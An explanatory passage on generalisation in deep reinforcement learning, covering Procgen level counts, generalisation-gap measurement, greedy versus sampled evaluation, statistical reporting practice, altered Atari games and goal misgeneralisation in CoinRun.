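Agents with 100 training levels scored about a sixth as much on new levels as on familiar ones, a far steeper drop than in CoinRun. The gap had almost disappeared by 6,400 levels, but with the same amount of training, scores on new levels kept rising, from 11.38 at 6,400 levels to 15.89 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with unlimited levels improved further with longer training, and plateaued at about 20 points after some 6 billion steps.

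In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the goal in a maze between 3 and 25 squares wide, and sees only the 9 by 9 squares around itself. With 1,000 training mazes, agents solved 92.09% of those mazes and 68.13% of new ones. Some of that 68% probably comes from very small mazes, which need hardly any searching. With 16,000 training mazes, the scores were 99.19% and 87.49%, and the gap closed completely only with 128,000 training mazes.

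RandomMazes therefore needs many more levels than CoinRun, although it looks far simpler. Shrinking the image made no noticeable difference to the overfitting, so rich graphics are not the only reason agents need so many levels. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the need for memory is part of the problem and that LSTMs may be poorly suited to it, but they didn't test any other kind of memory.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

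In CoinRun-Platforms, training scores fell from 14.04 to 10.36 as the number of levels grew from 100 to 1,600, then rose to 15.96 as it grew further. The fall is expected, because agents had to spread the same amount of practice over more levels and couldn't memorise each one as well. More surprisingly, agents that almost never played the same level twice did better on new levels than other agents did on 100 levels they had played at least 20,000 times each.

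In supervised learning, performance on the training examples usually drops as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. A reinforcement learning agent, however, has to generate its own data. If it never gets past the first monster, it never experiences what comes after, and if it never reaches a reward, it has nothing to learn from. Replaying the same hard level thousands of times doesn't necessarily help.

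Cobbe and colleagues explain the rise by an implicit curriculum, meaning that the agent's practice goes from easy to hard without anyone sorting the levels. Some levels happen to be much easier than others, and an untrained agent earns most of its early rewards on those. If the agent has only a few levels, it can improve on the easy ones by memorising them, which doesn't help it with the hard ones. With many levels, memorising is less practical and general skills are more useful. Generalisation then helps during training too, because an agent that has learned to jump over monsters in easy levels can get further into hard ones, where it finds new rewards to learn from.

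An experiment in an appendix to the Procgen paper fits this account. For each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues hand-picked one hard level and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the agents' average return was zero in every game, although PPO makes good progress in these games when it trains on a wide range of levels. But the researchers chose levels where random play would almost never find a reward, so the result shows how badly exploration can fail without variety but doesn't show how often this happens.

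Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem, also provides some informal evidence. The forum post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes training a reduced version of IMPALA-CNN with five convolutional layers. This network failed to learn a successful policy from the usual 200 to 500 levels but mastered the game with unlimited levels, whereas the full-sized network can learn Heist from a limited set. The small network may have lacked the capacity to memorise hundreds of levels, so it could only succeed by learning a general rule. The mix of easy and hard levels could also explain the result, and testing this would require varying the mix while keeping the number of levels fixed.

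### Sixteen games and a common protocol

Procgen includes 16 games in various styles, because a few platform games and mazes can't show how many training levels agents need in general. Among them are an updated CoinRun, the space shooter StarPilot, and BigFish, where a fish grows by eating smaller ones. Miner and Leaper are based on the Boulderdash and Frogs games that Justesen and colleagues used. In each game, the generator determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. All the games share 15 actions, so researchers can use one network design for all of them. At least 99% of levels should be solvable, although the generators don't guarantee that any given level is.

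Each game has two settings. These change the overall mix of levels, and individual levels still vary a great deal in difficulty within each setting:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Computing time on a graphics processor, per game | about 24 hours | about 3 hours |

Scores in the 16 games are on different scales, so Cobbe and colleagues convert the average return $R$ in each game to a normalised return before averaging across games:

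$$R_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* sets $R_{\min}$ to the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. For most games, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. For three games, it is estimated by generating many levels and averaging the most that an agent could earn. For StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical limit isn't obvious, it is the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps. A normalised return of 0 therefore means that the agent plays no better than a blind one, and 1 means that it plays about as well as possible.

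The blind agent does surprisingly well in some games. In CoinRun it averages 5 points out of 10, so it gets the coin about half the time, presumably by running right and jumping. An agent that averages 8 points therefore has a normalised return of $(8-5)/(10-5) = 0.6$, not 0.8. The blind agent scores 4 out of 10 on the hard setting of Maze and 0 out of 40 in BigFish.

For the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents with IMPALA-CNN on between 100 and 100,000 hard levels of each game, with four runs per condition. They also tried wider versions of this network, which did better, and Nature-CNN, which almost completely failed to train. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, training scores rose once the number of levels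 passed a certain point, as they had in CoinRun-Platforms.

The standard training set of 500 levels is far smaller than what agents need to close the gap in many games. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately chose a number near the point where generalisation starts to appear, to leave room for better methods to show an improvement. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post announcing the suite, puts that point at 500 to 1,000 levels for all the games. A large gap for PPO under the standard protocol is therefore partly a result of how the benchmark was set up, and the same agent trained on 20 times as many levels might have almost no gap. In a few games the gap is small at 500 levels, but only because the agents play badly on both training and new levels.

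Other experiments confirm that the number of levels needed depends on the game. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), agents needed about 1,000 training levels in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and more than 10,000 in the Procgen games to perform as well on new levels as on training levels. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels.

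The number of training levels needed also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and searches through possible moves before choosing one. After training on 500 hard levels per game, MuZero reached an average normalised return of 0.50 on new levels, while a similar agent without the prediction and search reached 0.36. Also training MuZero to predict its own future internal representations raised the score to 0.64.

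Anand and colleagues then compared MuZero with and without an extra prediction objective of this kind on 10, 100, 500 and unlimited levels. The extra objective helped a lot with 100 levels or more, but hardly at all with 10. Similarly, IMPALA-CNN did no better than Nature-CNN on CoinRun until there were enough levels. The thresholds differ, though, so neither is a general minimum.

In all of these experiments, the number of different levels matters, not just the amount of play. The CoinRun agents all trained for 256 million steps, and those that trained on more levels did better on new ones. *RLVE* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can generate and check. Adding new kinds of problem consistently improved results on 50 held-out kinds. More problems of the same kind were not enough, even though each generator could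 produce them without limit. A kind of problem is more like a whole game than a level, so the parallel with Procgen is loose.

### Levels in a fixed order

In all of the experiments above, each episode began on a level drawn at random from the training set. In their fixed-sequence experiment, designed to imitate Atari games, Cobbe and colleagues instead started every episode on the same first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and a failure at any point ended the episode. They ran the experiment in all 16 Procgen games, using the easy setting to make training more manageable. The sequence had no end in principle, but they report that agents rarely got beyond the twentieth level.

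The agents' scores rose as they got further along the sequence, then collapsed when the researchers tested them on randomly chosen sequences and changed nothing else. This collapse is the basis for the conclusion that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

The training procedure helps to explain why. An agent plays the first level in every episode, but it only reaches the tenth if it has completed the previous nine, so most of its practice is on the first few levels. Although the supply of levels is endless, the agent in effect has a training set of about 20. Memorising the early levels is also the quickest way to improve, because a mistake there makes the agent miss everything that would have come after it.

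The scoring makes the contrast look larger, however, because each score in this experiment is the total for a run of levels that ends at the first failure. An agent that solves each level with probability $p$, independently of the others, completes $p/(1-p)$ levels on average before it fails. That is 19 levels if $p$ is 95% but only 2 if $p$ is 67%, so an agent that could solve two thirds of new levels would get about a tenth of the score of one that could solve 95%. The collapse shows that agents had learned far less about new levels than their training scores implied, but we can't tell from the totals how many individual new levels they could still solve.

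### When nothing carries over

Agents trained on a small set of CoinRun levels therefore do transfer some skill to new ones. After training on 100 randomly drawn levels, they solved about 67% of new levels. That figure somewhat overstates their transfer, because a blind agent gets the coin about half the time in the Procgen version of CoinRun. If the same baseline applied to the original CoinRun, the trained agents' normalised return would be about 0.34 on new levels and 0.99 on their training levels. This suggests that they kept about a third of their advantage over a blind agent when they moved to new levels. The comparison is only approximate, because the Procgen version is harder: it leaves out the two squares that show the character's speed.

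In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mandi, Abbeel and James found further signs of transfer in CoinRun. They trained agents with PPO for 100 million steps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then tested them on 20 new levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on the new ones before practising on them. When allowed to practise on each new level for 2 million steps, agents from all three groups learned faster and ended up playing better than agents that started from scratch, so even 100 training levels had taught them something useful for new levels.

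"No transfer" is a fair description of some other cases. The fixed-sequence agents come close to it, if Cobbe and colleagues are right about how little those agents had learned. Procgen's Maze, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, is a clearer example. In an experiment in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), PPO agents trained on only a few mazes did worse on new ones than a policy that chose its actions at random. A random policy will sometimes reach the cheese, at least in a small maze, whereas an agent that has memorised the wrong route can keep walking into the same wall until time runs out.

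## What a reported generalisation gap measures

An agent that plays every level badly can have a small generalisation gap, so a small gap alone does not show that the agent plays well. A respectable score on new levels is also weak evidence of skill if random button presses would score as high.

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) encountered the first problem on Procgen in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*. They compared rules for choosing which of 200 training levels a PPO agent practises on next. One rule favoured levels that were hard to identify from the activity inside the agent's network, since an agent that can't tell levels apart can't memorise a separate solution for each. This rule narrowed the gap more than any other, but it worsened performance on the training levels so much that the harm outweighed the benefit.

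To guard against the second problem, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes reporting every gap with a random floor, the average return of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels. Procgen's normalised return already has a lower reference point, but it is a fixed constant for each game. Keshari measures the floor separately on the training and held-out levels, using the same test program as for the trained agent. This takes a few minutes.

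### Sampled and greedy play

Researchers can test a PPO agent by sampling its actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training, or by always choosing the most likely action, which is called greedy play. If one action has a probability of 99%, the two methods produce nearly the same behaviour. But if going left has a probability of 30% and going right has 28%, a sampling agent goes each way about equally often, while a greedy agent always goes left.

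Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million. There were six runs per game, three with IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines image features from several scales. Keshari then tested every agent under both rules on the training levels and on 100 held-out levels, with 384 episodes for each combination. These are the averages over the six runs:

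| Game | Random floor, new levels | Sampled, new levels | Greedy, new levels | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
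| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

On new levels in Miner, agents that sampled their actions scored five times the random-play score, and all six runs were above it. When the same six networks played greedily on those levels, all of them scored below it. A researcher who tested only greedy play would conclude that nothing had carried over from training, although a good deal had.

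No correction factor converts greedy scores into sampled scores, because the difference between them changes direction from game to game. Greedy play scored better in all six FruitBot runs and in five of the six BossFight runs. In StarPilot, where the policies were closest to deterministic, the two rules gave about the same result.

Choosing actions greedily rather than by sampling also changes the gap. In Heist, the greedy gap is less than half the sampled gap because the greedy agents do worse than random play on both training and new levels, not because they generalise better. They averaged 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on new ones, while random play averaged 3.54 and 3.15.

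Keshari suggests that greedy agents get stuck repeating a failed route, and that random variation in their actions would eventually get them off it, but did not isolate this mechanism. Procgen's duplicate actions are another possible explanation. In Miner, for example, three actions move left, so a policy can give left the highest total probability even though its single most likely action is something else. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of duplicate actions before choosing the likeliest. The greedy scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor, so duplicate actions are probably not the main cause.

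### Scores that are close to chance

A Heist level gives 10 points for success and nothing otherwise, so average scores convert directly to success rates. The sampled agents solved about 29% of new levels, compared with about 32% for random play. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score (agents minus random play) runs from −0.86 to 0.31 points, so the agents may have been slightly better or slightly worse than random play.

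Keshari also trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps. In Heist, the sampled score rose from 4.42 to 6.94 on training levels, but only from 2.88 to 3.00 on new levels. These longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the rise. Still, "no transfer" describes Heist fairly in this experiment, because the agents learned their training levels but showed no measurable advantage over random play on new ones.

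After this longer training, the gap in Heist was 4.47 for IMPALA-CNN and 3.41 for the other network. The difference is statistically solid, but it is weak evidence that one network generalises better, because both scored close to the floor on new levels.

Agents can have a small generalisation gap and still play poorly on both training and test levels. CoinRun's gap was only 0.02, but the agents averaged about 5.7 out of 10 on both sets. That is well above the 3.28 from random play but only a little above the 5 points that an agent trained without seeing the screen can get. Beating random play doesn't show that an agent plays well, and the blind agent is a stricter baseline. In Dodgeball, the trained agents beat random play but scored below the blind agent's 1.5.

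Measuring how undecided a policy is can't replace comparing its score with the floor set by chance. Indecision is usually measured by entropy, which is 0 when one action has all the probability and 2.71 when all 15 actions are equally likely. Policies trained on the game Miner had an entropy of 2.09, which looks high for a trained agent, yet they scored far above chance. About two thirds of that entropy came from spreading probability over buttons that do the same thing.

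### What the published code does

Keshari also read the released test code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original Procgen paper's. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions when testing PPO and similar agents. In nine, the line of code that runs the test does not explicitly choose how to select actions. Three of these rely on a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step from training. The other two, UCB-DrAC and Impoola, deliberately choose sampling.

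Sampling actions is a sensible choice because it measures the policy that the algorithm trained, except with DQN and its relatives, which train the greedy policy. Keshari found no project that measured training and test scores by different procedures, and does not claim that any published number is wrong. The collapse of greedy play in Miner therefore gives no reason to doubt Cobbe and colleagues' Procgen results. Comparing results across studies is risky, however, because a researcher who tests greedily may get a very different score from the same network.

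Keshari, an independent researcher working alone, tested one algorithm on half of Procgen's games. The agents were weak, with an average normalised return of 0.19 on new levels. Their training was short, and Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards, which may also have held them back. Stronger agents may favour one action more strongly, and the choice of rule would then matter less, although greedy play in Heist was still below the floor after 25 million steps. Six runs per game were too few to show whether the BigFish and BossFight agents beat random play.

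### Comparing methods with few training runs

Training the same algorithm twice can produce quite different agents, because the initial weights and the agent's exploration are random. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that researchers usually report between 3 and 10 runs. To test how reliable such results are, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a study with fewer runs would have reported.

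The median score across games, the usual summary on this benchmark, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reasonably certain. With five runs, the advantage of the algorithm SPR over DrQ could lie anywhere between −0.09 and 0.18, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. The test procedure could also reverse a ranking. The reported score for the algorithm CURL was its best result from ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

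"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To calculate it, researchers pool the normalised scores of all runs on all games, discard the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest. With 16 games and 10 runs each, they average the middle 80 of 160 scores. A few extreme results can't dominate this average, and researchers need far fewer runs to detect a given improvement than they would with the median.

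A bootstrap interval then indicates how uncertain the result is. A program draws runs at random from each game's existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On the Atari games, these intervals were reliable with about 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3.

An interval for a single game can't draw on runs from the other games, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it needs at least 20 to 30 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly suggests about 20 runs for DQN on a small navigation task. Keshari's intervals for individual games use six runs, so they are probably too narrow. This hardly matters for Miner, where the difference from the floor is huge, but it adds to the uncertainty about Heist. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for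 safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval, averaged over tasks, extended about 90% of the mean score in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined six methods on Procgen, using 10 runs per game. Researchers had often divided each method's score by PPO's score before averaging over games, which gives great weight to games where PPO does badly. In BigFish, for example, an improvement from 2 points to 6 would triple the score relative to PPO but add only 0.10 to the normalised return. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the normalised return instead. They also calculate how likely method $X$ is to beat method $Y$ on a randomly chosen game out of $M$:

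$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m)$$

Here $X_m$ and $Y_m$ are the scores of a randomly chosen run of each method on game $m$. UCB-DrAC, which automatically selects a form of data augmentation, had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which selects training levels, although earlier work had claimed an improvement. Several other claimed improvements had a probability of 50–70%. These figures don't measure the size of the difference, so a probability of 60% may still reflect a real gain, but it does not support a simple claim that one method is better.

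The interquartile mean is better suited to ranking methods than to studying failure. If agents score no better than chance in a quarter of the games, as they might in games like Heist, the interquartile mean may discard those scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which shows the failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of altered Atari games, used both the interquartile mean and the bootstrap intervals.

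Better statistics also can't correct for differences in code or tuning. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three beat human scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from recorded data and found that careful tuning and the choice of tasks each changed the ranking of algorithms, even when the ranking used the interquartile mean.

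### What a report of a gap should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a gap:

- The scores on training and held-out levels, with the random floor for each. Kirk and colleagues suggest using the gap to separate methods with similar held-out scores.
- The rule for choosing actions, which should be the same on both sets of levels.
- The version of the agent. Six of the codebases that Keshari read report a running average of test episodes played during training, which mixes several versions of the policy.
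- The seed that selects the test levels. Procgen picks a different selection each time unless the researcher fixes it. When Keshari compared the two networks' scores on new Heist levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three selections, so the difference was statistically significant on some and not on others.
- The number of training runs and an interval for the result, preferably with the score of every run.
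- The statistical tests, chosen before the analysis and corrected for the number of games. Under a simpler test, Keshari would have counted three games in which greedy play was at or below chance, whereas the planned test found two that were significantly below it. Keshari wrote that plan after seeing some initial results, so it offers less protection than one written in advance.
- The implementation of each algorithm and how much tuning it received.

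## Games altered after training: Atari variants and the moved coin

Held-out levels from the same generator can't expose habits that work on every level it builds, such as running right in CoinRun without looking for the coin. To find such habits, researchers train an agent on the normal game, change something about the game, and test the agent without further training. If the score drops, the policy probably depended on whatever they changed, provided the altered game still requires much the same skill.

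### The built-in modes of Atari games

Many Atari 2600 games had alternative versions that players could select on the console. Changing the mode might speed up the traffic or make the enemies invisible, and changing the difficulty might make the player's ship wider and easier to hit. In the standard research software, 48 games have more than one version, and together they have 414. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) proposed using these versions to test generalisation. The games' designers made the versions to entertain people, not to make learning algorithms fail.

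Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine other versions. For comparison, they also trained DQN from scratch on each of those nine for the same length of time. These are the average scores over five training runs:

| Game | What changes | Default version | Changed version, no practice | Changed version, trained from scratch |
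|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Some cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway | Faster, denser traffic with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway | The same, and a collision sends the player back to the start | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hero | Play starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Hero | Play starts at a later level still | 9,034 | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout | Bricks are invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
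| Space Invaders | Shields move from side to side | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move and the player's ship is wider | 699 | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders | Aliens are invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 |

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up the screen across lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. Going up while avoiding cars works in every version, but DQN evidently learned a narrower strategy. When some of the cars varied their speed, its score halved. With faster traffic and buses, it almost never got across.

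Farebrother and colleagues also measured the score from repeating the single best action throughout the game, which is a useful baseline. In Freeway with faster traffic, this baseline is 5.0 points and DQN scored only 0.2, so it is fair to say that nothing transferred. But when the cars varied their speed, DQN scored about twice the baseline of 7.5. It also kept much of its skill at Breakout when the bricks were invisible, scoring 43.4 against a baseline of 1.8.

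The Hero results are harder to interpret because the agents had only reached level 3 or 4 of the default game, so starting at level 5 put them in mazes they had never seen. DQN scored 82, barely above the floor of 76. Farebrother and colleagues note that level 5 adds very few new mechanics, and suspect that the agents had memorised routes.

To look for overfitting directly, they tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training. In both versions with faster traffic, training on the default game raised scores at first and then lowered them, even as the agents kept improving on the default version. When only the cars' speed varied, scores levelled off instead of falling. The other three games showed no clear rise and fall.

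A policy that fails immediately may still contain something useful. After another 50 million frames of practice on Freeway with faster traffic, the trained agents scored 22.5, whereas agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames scored only 7.5. Farebrother and colleagues suggest a modest explanation: rewards are so rare in this version that an agent already inclined to go up finds them sooner. In Hero starting at level 5, by contrast, the agents with previous training reached 497 after their extra practice, well below the 1,425 of agents that had trained from scratch for only 50 million frames. (Dropout and an L2 penalty, two common forms of regularisation, made the learned networks more useful as a starting point.)

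Most of these versions are harder than the default or hide part of the screen, so a person switching to them might also score lower. A drop in score therefore reflects both the agent's dependence on the details of the default game and the greater difficulty of the new version.

### Making the games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tries to separate the two by making games easier. It uses HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, most of them simplified. An agent that understands a task should not score lower when the task becomes easier.

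An Atari game stores current object positions and other details as numbers in the console's memory. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting some of these numbers while the game runs. For instance, repeatedly writing the same position for a moving object holds it still. This doesn't require the game's source code, but it can only change what the game keeps in memory, so it mostly switches things off. In the platform game Kangaroo, HackAtari can stop monkeys from appearing but can't move the ladders.

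Some of the simplified games look almost trivial. The HackAtari team's project page gives the example of crossing a road with no moving cars, which agents still fail to do. Faster traffic could at least partly explain the failure in Farebrother and colleagues' tests on Freeway, but it can't explain this one.

Pong is the clearest example of why this happens. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side scores when the other misses. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent that lines up its own paddle with its opponent's will usually be close to the right place. The opponent's position is a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task depends on. As long as the opponent behaves normally, an agent can win by following the paddle instead of the ball, and the training objective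 does little to correct this.

The researchers then made the opponent's paddle stand still. This should make Pong much easier, since a paddle that never moves will miss most shots. Yet the scores of five of the six agents collapsed, while the score of the agent trained with IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6. Agents trained on ordinary Pong therefore don't always depend on the opponent's paddle moving.

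Changing the cue and watching the agent fail is stronger evidence than a map of the pixels that influence the network, because it shows an effect on the score. The test is still imperfect, because an opponent that stands still returns fewer balls, and from different places, so the agent also faces an unusual mix of shots. To isolate the shortcut, researchers could let the opponent play normally and hide its paddle from the agent's image. If the agent still failed, the ball's paths could not be the cause.

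IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison, but its average score on the altered games remained above a human expert's. This is possible because trained agents can far exceed human scores in some Atari games. An agent that starts at six times the expert's score and loses half of it still scores three times as high as the expert. The study therefore shows that these agents lose much of their own skill when the game becomes easier, not that they play the altered games worse than people overall.

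### The comparison with human players

The researchers had people play both versions of each game to check whether the changes made it easier. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, so for most of the games the results support the claim that the agents did worse at something easier. In Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell clearly. The altered version was apparently not easier for them, so an agent's lower score there is not evidence that it failed at a simpler task.

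According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and the researchers kept data from 128, but the main text also gives the number of participants as 134. As of January 2026, the paper's archived public record listed only the original May 2025 version, with no revision to resolve the discrepancy. A difference of six people is unlikely to affect a pattern seen in 13 of 15 games, but the exact sample behind the averages is unclear.

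A more serious objection is that people bring years of relevant knowledge to these games. They already know that moving cars are dangerous and that a ball has to be hit, while the agent has only ever seen one game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by having people play versions of a simple game with familiar visual cues removed, such as the appearance of recognisable objects. Removing some kinds of cues increased the time people needed to finish the game from about 2 minutes to over 20.

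HackAtari's simplified games mostly keep such cues. A stationary car still looks like a car, so human players can use what they already know about cars. The agents lack such broad experience, and their weights stay fixed during the test, while people continue to learn as they play. The study therefore can't show how well people would adapt if they had to learn each game from nothing.

The HackAtari paper doesn't cite the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, but its results allow a partial answer to the objection. Although prior knowledge may explain why people cope with a stationary opponent in Pong, the agents' failure is clear without comparing them with people. The agents had learned to win in a way that stopped working when the opponent became easier to beat. The objection is stronger against the paper's broader conclusion about human intelligence, since some of the difference between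 people and agents may come from what people already knew.

### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

One possible remedy is to give the agent a description of the objects on the screen, so that it doesn't have to find them in the pixels. In Pong, the description might contain the positions of the ball and both paddles. The HackAtari study tested agents that use such descriptions and found that they coped with changes of colour but not with most changes to the rules.

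Agents that receive only the objects' positions resist colour changes partly because their input leaves colour out. Earlier tools for Atari read these positions from the console's memory, and a ball has the same position whether it is white or red. An agent that had to find the objects itself in a recoloured image might make mistakes that this test can't reveal.

Rule changes are different because a list of objects can contain the same shortcuts as the image. In Pong, the list includes the opponent's paddle, whose height still predicts the height of the ball, so an agent can learn to follow that number just as it can learn to follow the paddle's pixels. Object descriptions remove the need to recognise objects in the image, but they don't determine which objects the policy will depend on.

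### Rebuilding the games

Overwriting memory allows only some changes, and the original games run slowly. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors. Researchers can edit the code directly, for instance to move the ladders in Kangaroo, replace the artwork or turn a bonus into a penalty. A PPO agent that learns from pixels can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so it is practical to test many changes.

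Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on the normal versions of 15 games for 10 million steps, with three runs per game, then tested the agents on altered versions. Scores fell in most cases. In several games, agents that played from pixels failed when only the artwork changed. The results extend the HackAtari findings to a wider range of changes, but they are not independent confirmation because several researchers worked on both studies.

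They also report that the absolute size of the change in score stayed well above zero, and conclude that scores consistently collapse. This measure can't support that conclusion alone, because large improvements would raise it as much as large losses. The better evidence is that most of the changes were negative. The study also used only three runs per game, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the type of interval used here tends to be too narrow with so few.

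Some of the 15 games are poor tests for another reason. Montezuma's Revenge offers so few rewards that standard algorithms barely learn either the original or the rewritten version. If an agent scores close to zero on the normal game, its score can't fall much on an altered one, whatever it has learned.

Greater freedom to edit a game also makes it easier to design an unfair test. If researchers turn a bonus into a penalty without any sign on the screen, an agent that keeps collecting it is doing what earned reward in training. A person without instructions would make the same mistake at first. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommend reporting them separately from changes that only affect appearance or make the game simpler. An average over both kinds would mix avoidable failures with unavoidable ones.

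The rewritten games are not exact copies of the originals and may differ slightly in timing or collisions. Learning curves were similar on both versions, and agents found the same shortcuts in games such as Kangaroo. The rewritten games are therefore useful for studying shortcuts, but scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

### The moved coin

When the opponent in Pong stands still, most agents stop playing well. Moving the coin in CoinRun produces a different kind of failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on the Procgen version of the game, with the coin in its usual place beside the right-hand wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

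The agents still avoided enemies and crossed obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or otherwise stops acting sensibly.

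An agent that misses the coin earns nothing, whether it died at the first saw or ran past the coin to the far wall, so a low return doesn't show which failure occurred. The researchers therefore measured how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those used in training and, separately, how often they missed the coin but reached the end on levels where the coin was placed randomly.

The number of coins collected can also be misleading, because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, gives figures for a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin moved, this agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting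 stuck.

Langosco and colleagues addressed the same problem by calculating how often an agent would run into the coin if it were invisible. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the right-hand end missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this calculation predicted. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced their behaviour, so "ignores the coin" describes the general pattern well, but not every episode.

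An agent that solves nearly all held-out levels may still have learned to run right rather than go to the coin. Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help, because both behaviours earn the same reward on all of them.

### When a failure counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Saying that an agent pursues a goal needs some justification, since a policy is only a rule for choosing actions. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test that compares two explanations of what an agent did in an episode. Let $\tau$ be the trajectory, the record of situations and actions in that episode. The first explanation is that the agent was trying to maximise some reward function $R$, and the second is that it was following some fixed rule $d$, which they call a device, with no goal behind it. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

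$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

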